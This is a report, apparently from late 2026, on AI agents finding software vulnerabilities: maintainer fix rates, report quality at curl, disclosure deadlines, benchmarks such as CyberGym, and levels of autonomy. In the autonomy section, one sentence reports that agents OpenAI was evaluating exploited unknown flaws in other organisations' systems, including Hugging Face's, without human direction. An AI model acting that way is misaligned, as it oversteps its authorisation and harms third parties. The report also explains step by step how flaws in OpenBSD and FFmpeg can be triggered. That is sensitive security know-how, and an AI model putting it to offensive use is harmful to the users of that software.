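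The most informative comparison in the table is between two older services, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot. Within 90 days, projects fixed 71% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz reported, while kernel developers fixed 26% of those syzbot reported. Neither AI nor the age of the reports can explain the gap, because both services find crashes by fuzzing and both figures cover the same length of time. Projects sign up for OSS-Fuzz and make its reports part of their routine, whereas the kernel's developers receive syzbot's reports in bulk. This suggests that a project's readiness for reports matters a great deal, although the kernel is an unusual project and its bugs may be harder to fix.

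Paid staff also seem to help get bugs fixed. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix bugs whose reports credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for all outside reports in 2026. Lbath and colleagues also found that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code than before. These organisations could assign people to the work, which volunteer projects usually can't.

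### How curl's reports changed

The curl project has received reports from many people and tools, so its records show how the quality of AI-assisted reports has changed. In 2025 the reports were mostly bad. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid before the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities, according to the summary of a talk by Stenberg in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some of the invalid reports described functions that didn't exist, and others warned about a common C function merely because programmers can misuse it.

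Yet some AI-assisted reports were good even then. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The list led the maintainers to merge about 50 fixes, and few of the other items were completely wrong. Rogers knew how to use the tool, apparently unlike many of the people hoping for a reward.

The project stopped offering rewards on 1 February 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and email, then returned to HackerOne about a month later (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). After that, the made-up reports almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes the new difficulty as "high volume, high quality". Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day,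 and nearly all involved AI.

In April, about 15 to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI tools became common. For much of 2026, about another 43% described an ordinary bug. That leaves roughly four in ten reports that led to neither, which maintainers still have to read.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but it probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The poll was informal, but so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rules in the same month, so better models are a more plausible cause.

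Even a capable model's findings can be overstated. In May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent the maintainers a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations already covered in curl's documentation. The scan also found about twenty bugs not labeled as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months, so fewer easy bugs remained.

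### The work behind each report

By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and each needed a fix and a public advisory. Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, but by mid-year he was working more than ever.

Most of the flaws were minor, but one report led the project to release version 8.23.0 several weeks early, on 14 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, calls that report rather significant. The release was also to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

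On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that more people would help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will also see these flaws a little earlier. The project can't ignore minor flaws, because a reporter can appeal to the CVE programme, and another organisation may then issue a CVE record.

Curl is better off than most projects because some of its maintainers work on it full time. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones got about one a month (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Some now get hundreds at a time, as radare2 did.

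Few projects have the money to hire people for this. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, received about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

### Why wolfSSL's figures look so different

Lbath and colleagues contrast the roughly 5% of reports that curl confirmed in 2025 with 97% at wolfSSL, a company that makes an open-source encryption library and employs Stenberg to work on curl. The two figures cover different kinds of report. Curl's figure covers everything strangers sent in, often hoping for a reward. The 97% comes from a wolfSSL article about its part in Anthropic's open-source security programme in October 2026.

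Reports from the same company's models are a fairer comparison. Of the 45 that OSS Scanner sent to curl, 91% described real problems, close to wolfSSL's 97%, but only 11% met curl's standard for a vulnerability. wolfSSL's 97% would therefore be a much stronger result if it counts accepted vulnerabilities and not just real problems.

Anthropic's models found more serious flaws in wolfSSL. The dashboard's public CVE records include 13 for wolfSSL and none for curl. One of the 13 is a critical flaw that let an attacker forge the certificates programs use to check who they are connecting to. The library has about two million lines, and wolfSSL says its average time from report to fix is 36 hours. The company's business depends on the library, so it has good reason to keep people available for this work.

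### GitHub and Microsoft's 99 checked reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published results from a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which people did most of the checking before maintainers saw any findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026) say in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

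商傳媒's news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft's security model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix. By 15 November the projects' maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release.

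Checking the reports took about two days per project on average. Each project received 16 or 17 reports, so each report took about an hour of work if one researcher did the checking, or closer to seven hours if all seven spent two days on every project. The maintainers would otherwise have had to do this work themselves. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

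The 56% fix rate is more than twice that of Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports, even though the MDASH projects received more reports each than Anthropic's 680 projects, which averaged between seven and eight. The number of reports alone is therefore unlikely to determine how many get fixed. But the comparison is limited because the six MDASH projects were probably more willing and able to respond than a typical project. All six had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security and took part in the pilot.

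The proposed fixes may also have helped. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits counts 2,036 reports. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them and had yet to decide on fixes for another 213. About 69% of the reports with a fix had it merged, compared with 23% of all reports. Part of that difference arises because people write fixes mainly for bugs they have confirmed, and perhaps for the easier ones. The other 1,357 reports, or two thirds, had no fix to merge, although some of them may have been invalid. A Netty maintainer in the MDASH pilot said that the bottleneck had shifted from finding bugs to fixing them.

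### When nobody answers

Maintainers hadn't answered 1,452 of the reports Anthropic had sent by November. Most researchers deal with silence by setting a deadline. They report a flaw privately, give the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix, and then publish the details. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer. Publishing the details warns users but also reveals the flaw to attackers, whether or not a fix exists.

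For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for two more weeks. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator and will normally publish when the deadline expires.

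Shorter deadlines make sense if other people are likely to find the same flaw. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux developers now ask reporters to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

For a volunteer, though, 30 days is little time. The median time to a fix in the Zero Day Initiative's sample was more than three months, and that sample covered only cases where the vendor produced a fix. Unless Anthropic has since removed some as duplicates, at least 967 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May had no known fix in November, well over 90 days after it reported them. The dashboard's main figures don't include how many flaws Anthropic made public without a fix, so they don't show how often the deadline worked as intended.

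Attackers can act quickly after publication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those added within 90 days of the CVE record's publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Most vulnerabilities never enter the catalogue, and one in a plugin with a few hundred users is unlikely to, so these figures don't predict how soon attackers will target small projects. CISA might never learn of an automated attack on every site that runs such a plugin.

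Users of an abandoned project have to protect themselves. They can remove the software, repair their own copy or switch to a fork, a copy that other people develop separately. A fork helps only if somebody maintains it and users learn that it exists. Programs that depend on the original package will keep downloading it until their developers switch the dependency to the fork. If the tool library's volunteer had moved away, the neighbourhood would need to find someone else to install a fix, even if an agent had already written it.

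There is little evidence on how often any of this works. None of the programmes in Lbath and colleagues' table separates abandoned projects from active ones or counts fixes in forks. They mostly target widely used software, where somebody is more likely to answer. A project that doesn't answer a report isn't necessarily abandoned, as the silence of the npm maintainers showed. To measure this, researchers would have to report flaws in a random sample of old packages and check a year later which maintainers had replied, which had released a fix and which packages people were still downloading.

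## From known bug patterns to zero-days in heavily audited code

Anthropic's bulk reports concern widely used software, some of which specialists have examined for years. The flaws in WordPress plugins and npm packages were mostly familiar mistakes in code that few people had read. Both kinds of finding get called "novel", a word that can mean at least three things:

- the maintainers didn't know about the flaw, which makes it a zero-day;
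- experts and testing tools had examined the code for years and missed it;
- the flaw belongs to a vulnerability class that nobody had described before.

| Flaw | Unknown to maintainers | Missed by years of expert review | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the tool library's search page | Yes | No | No |
| 36 taint-style flaws in recent npm packages | Probably | Probably not | No |
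| 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | Yes | Yes | No |

Many of the agents' findings are only new instances of known bug classes. CSET notes that human researchers also spend much of their time looking for such instances.

Tools can miss even a familiar type of flaw. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, which had an unpublished file inclusion flaw. In this type of flaw, input decides which file the program loads and runs, and the usual fix is to choose the file from a fixed list. Semgrep's scanner missed it, and so did an agent called Strix after almost 12 hours of work. Leading models found it only some of the time. A smaller model running on the tester's own computer found it every time, because a simple program made it go through the repository file by file.

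### A flaw that survived 27 years of review

The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see, even when looking at the right page of code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Computers using TCP, the protocol beneath most internet traffic, number the bytes they send so that the receiver can confirm which ones arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has also accepted confirmations of separate ranges. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender keeps a list of holes, in this case only bytes 11 to 14, and resends just those bytes.

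When a confirmation comes in, OpenBSD checks that the end of the range is among the bytes it is currently sending, but it doesn't check the start, which is normally harmless. The code that updates the list also assumes that a single confirmation can't delete the only hole and add a new one after it. If one does, OpenBSD writes through a null pointer and the whole machine crashes.

An attacker can break this assumption by choosing a range start that OpenBSD treats as both before the hole and after the last confirmed byte. No byte number should meet both conditions, but OpenBSD compares two byte numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives the wrong result if they are extremely far apart. The attacker can choose such a start because OpenBSD checks only the end of the range. Checking the start as well would prevent this.

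Missing range checks, integer overflows and null pointers are well-known mistakes, but here each one looks harmless until someone works out how they combine.

### What makes audited code harder

An agent first has to find the flawed code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past flaws from 139 popular open-source projects. The median codebase had 613,227 lines in 1,811 files, and the median fix changed seven lines in one file.

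It then has to reason about the states the program could reach, and there are far too many to try. A program with only 20 independent on/off settings has 2^20 combinations, or about a million. CSET adds that no algorithm can decide for every program whether some path leads to an exploitable state. That limit also applies to people and fuzzers, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding a particular flaw.

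A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that reads and writes video files, could be triggered only in a rare situation. FFmpeg numbers the parts of a picture, records which part each block belongs to, and reserves one number to mean "none". Its counter for the parts had no upper limit, so a file with far more parts than ordinary video has could make a real part receive the reserved number. FFmpeg would then treat a block that doesn't exist as real and write outside its memory. Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010. Limiting the number of parts would be one way to fix it.

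Finally, someone has to show that the flaw matters. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program. A report can also point to the right code but describe the wrong problem. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how older models came close to a flaw in wolfSSL, the encryption library. In one run, a model found a missing check in the right function, but reported that some data might have the wrong length. In fact, the library never checked whether the method used to condense a message before signing suited the type of key. A maintainer who acted on the report could have added a length check and left the real flaw in place.

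### How Mythos Preview searched

Anthropic used a simple method to find the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. A model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents running Mythos Preview then started from different files, beginning with the highest rated. Each agent could run an isolated copy of the program, and its one-paragraph prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Another agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

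This comes close to repeating an audit many times with little direction. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

### Locating a flaw and recognising it

Ten days after Anthropic announced these findings, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a test of five other models on the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The FreeBSD flaw is a more ordinary mistake. FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network copies login data into a small block of memory without checking that it fits.

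Each model had eight attempts with the whole source file and eight with only the function that contained the flaw. The table shows how many attempts succeeded. With the whole file, an attempt succeeded if the model named the right function as its main finding. With only the function, it succeeded if the model recognised the FreeBSD flaw or explained at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw.

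| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenBSD, one function | 8 | 6 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, one function | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

(Semgrep's own tables disagree about one of Qwen's runs. The fifth model was DeepSeek R1, whose results differ between Semgrep's text and tables.)

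Semgrep's conclusion that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints" goes somewhat beyond the results. When given the whole file, GPT-5.4 picked out the FreeBSD flaw in two runs, and Claude mentioned the right function in seven of its eight runs, after first reporting something else. All three commercial models recognised the flaw every time they were given only the function.

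Being given the right function is a big hint, but an agent can do without it by going through a file piece by piece. Vidoc Security had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do this. The model first planned how to divide a file, and a separate agent then examined each piece, with permission to look elsewhere in the repository. The FreeBSD file came to 42 pieces, and both models found the flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg or wolfSSL flaws.

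Scanning a file this way cost less than $30. But Vidoc Security, which sells AI security tools, had already chosen the right files, and it doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other pieces.

False alarms could be the larger problem. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested smaller and cheaper models for AISLE, another company that sells AI security work. All eight models recognised the flaw when given the vulnerable FreeBSD function and some background. A reader then pointed out that one of them also reported a flaw in the repaired function. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. In a discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter objected that the original test didn't require the models to search for the flawed function among other code.

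If only one of the 42 pieces of the FreeBSD file had a flaw, a model with that error rate would report that flaw and about 27 false ones (two thirds of 41) in that file alone. The actual number of false reports would probably be lower, because the repaired function is unusually easy to mistake for the vulnerable one, which looks almost the same.

Semgrep describes discovery as far harder than verification. Its test with single functions measured something between the two, namely whether a model could recognise a flaw in code it was given. Fort's results show that a model can do this and still be unable to verify a flaw, since verification includes rejecting safe code. Mythos Preview's agents tested their suspicions by running the program, which for memory-safety flaws is a much better check than their own judgement.

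### CyberGym: from 18% to over 90%

CyberGym, a University of California, Berkeley benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in C and C++ projects, also gives agents a hint. In its usual setting, Level 1, an agent gets a description of the bug along with the vulnerable source code. To succeed, it must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026).

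When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Scores have little room left to rise, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

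The rise shows that agents have become very good at turning a description of a flaw into a proof of concept. It is weaker evidence that they can find flaws nobody has described. The Berkeley researchers did make some discoveries in their early tests, including 15 zero-days, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*.

CyberGym-E2E, the successor from the same group, removes the hint and requires an agent to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Shi and colleagues report that agents were good at writing patches, but that finding and triggering flaws remained difficult and lowered the overall scores. The patches in 1Password's study were much worse, but 1Password had chosen flaws that were hard to fix. The typical repair in CyberGym-E2E is small, and it counts as working if it passes the project's own tests.

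### Levels of autonomy and correctness

Benchmarks use flaws that someone has already found. Lbath and colleagues tracked what agents have done on real software by rating published results on two scales. One scale, for autonomy, is modelled on the levels of driving automation and depends on how much work is left to a person.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who carries out every step |
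| A2 | Carries out the steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human help |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

The correctness scale is based on precision. At C0 most results are wrong, and at C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published a figure for experts. C3 requires the same precision in heavily audited code.

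A person who only checks the results afterwards doesn't lower the autonomy level, so an agent can be at A4 and still create weeks of work for reviewers. The correctness scale excludes the detection rate, so missed flaws don't lower an agent's correctness rating.

For finding vulnerabilities, the main steps were:

| Date | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A3, C1 | Agents found zero-days that received CVE records |
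| June 2025 | A4, C1 | Organisations judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports genuine |
| August 2025 | A4, C2 | 97% of an agent's reported zero-days in Android apps confirmed |
| May 2026 | A4, C3 | Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 | A4, C2 for a public service | A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack |
| October 2026 | A4, C2 for an open-weight model | 94.5% of reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true |

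(An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.)

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating also reached A5. Without human direction, they exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

The only documented results at C3 come from models available to selected partners or used inside the companies that built them. The open-weight result came from Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment on one commercial codebase. Flaws were so common there that high precision was probably easier to reach than in OpenBSD.

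Open-weight models may be closing the gap. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts to exploit known browser flaws, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. It came out four months after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind across twelve security benchmarks.

Some of the steps are debatable. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them, and if that result is excluded, A4 begins in August 2025. The map also places RepoAudit at expert precision in May 2025 because maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it found. That figure appears to count only the 185 bugs left after the researchers' review. RepoAudit's precision in that scan was 86%, below the 90% standard.

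The dates also show when someone published good evidence, which may be well after a level became possible. Google's Big Sleep found an unknown memory-safety flaw in widely used software in 2024, and ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google believes this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw. Fort says that AISLE's system, which began work in mid-2025, has found 15 flaws with CVE records in OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts have studied for decades. These discoveries were in heavily audited code, but they can't count as C3 without a published precision.

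### A better model or more searching?

High and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much of this jump came from Mythos Preview's ability and how much from money, because Anthropic backed its search with up to $100 million in model credits for partners and open-source projects. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs. Vidoc Security's results with Opus 4.6 and AISLE's record both suggest this. AISLE counts five CVE records for itself and one for Anthropic in the OpenSSL release of April 2026, though AISLE chose this comparison.

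Anthropic has also compared models using an equal number of runs. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and software graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program in ten cases, which neither of the others did.

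A crash isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and a run of the stronger model may cost more. Still, doubling the number of crashes per run is a real improvement, and the difference in severity is larger. For discovery alone, the comparison suggests that someone willing to pay for more runs of the older model could have closed much of the gap, except on flaws it could never find.

### More old bugs in the public records

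Old bugs are turning up more often, as we would expect if agents can now find what experts missed. Lbath and colleagues looked at bugs that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical. From July to October 2026, people reported these bugs between 6 and 11 times as often per month as in 2025, depending on the type of software.

Much of that increase reflects a rise in CVE records of all kinds. New records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. October 2026 alone had 16,949, more than four times the previous year's monthly average. Among records with a known bug age, the share of old bugs rose by only six to nine percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for just 2 to 3% of records, so old bugs could have increased by a quite different multiple in software generally.

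The records also rarely show who or what found a bug. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 of them named an AI system, compared with 268 in 2025, but that is still under 3% of the total. Many finders don't mention their tools, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. Two other changes are consistent with AI causing much of the increase. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software nearly tripled, after never growing by more than 30% a year from 2019 to 2025. And 70% of the credits in 2026 went to people or groups who had never received one, a share that rose after several years of decline.

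Some practitioners expect the surge in bug discoveries to end once agents have searched existing code. Older research is divided on this. One study of OpenBSD found that discoveries declined after years of audits, while another found no clear decline in mature software. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, there was no sign by October that bugs were running out.

### No new vulnerability class so far

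There is no well-documented case of an AI discovering a new vulnerability class. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said it had revealed no new classes. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's Codex to find the HTTP/2 Bomb, which Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* describes as a combination of decade-old techniques that people had failed to connect.

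AI-discovered vulnerabilities contain a different mix of known bug classes from other vulnerabilities. In Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, half of the weaknesses in AI-discovered CVE records were memory corruption, compared with 18% in all records for 2026. Only 4% were injection flaws, compared with 23%. Agents report nearly the reverse in WordPress plugins and npm packages. The most likely reason is the choice of code that people have had agents search. The largest searches covered C and C++ programs, where a crash makes a finding easy to confirm, and obscure plugins often get no CVE record.

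The absence of a new class of flaw is weak evidence of a limit on what models can do, since people seldom discover one either. The usual tests also favour known classes, because each checks for the effect of a familiar kind of flaw. If an agent came up with a new kind of attack, there might be no existing test to confirm it, and a reviewer might file it under the nearest familiar category. The boundary between a new class and a new combination of known flaws is also blurry, and someone could arguably have put the OpenBSD flaw in its own category.

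### Will agents do most vulnerability research?

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. In his early 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he predicted that within months, much of the most important vulnerability research, and perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

Ptacek bases his argument on how researchers work: they match code against known classes of bug, then work out whether an attacker can reach the suspicious code and exploit it. Language models have been trained on both the published bug classes and a vast amount of source code. Success is easy to test, and an agent doesn't get bored. Ptacek estimates that human researchers spend a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on long, tedious puzzles.

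He had also heard from Carlini how simple the method was. Carlini ran the same short prompt on every file of a project with Opus 4.6, then asked the model to verify each report. Almost all of the reports that passed this check were real. In Ghost, a popular program for publishing websites, the model found an SQL injection that many attackers could have used.

None of the experienced researchers Ptacek consulted disputed the direction of his forecast, but some saw limits. One, at a large vendor, expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even when flaws are easy to find. Mythos Preview weakened that objection when, according to Carlini and colleagues, it combined four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Still, some 7,000 runs produced only ten complete takeovers, and most flaws don't lead to one.

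The same researcher thought people who combine agents with program analysis tools would get the best results. The evidence is mixed. Mythos Preview used a very simple setup to find flaws, but that setup included AddressSanitizer and let the model run the code. In the phpIPAM test and Vidoc Security's experiment, a procedure that forced the model to read everything made more difference than sophisticated analysis did.

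The objection that has held up best came from someone Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. The researcher agreed that agents would find working zero-days in everything, but only as variations on documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and whether agents can rediscover them is an open question. The findings since then don't settle that question because, however ingenious, they all recombine published ideas.

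Ptacek accepts that this leaves a role for people at the top of the field, but in his experience the findings that mattered most were usually the boring ones. He argues that ordinary software has owed much of its safety to a shortage of experts, who preferred to work on browsers and phones. Agents remove that protection from routers, printers and neglected web applications, where a plain SQL injection is enough for an attacker. Fixes may also be slow, since only a low share of bugs reported in bulk have been fixed.
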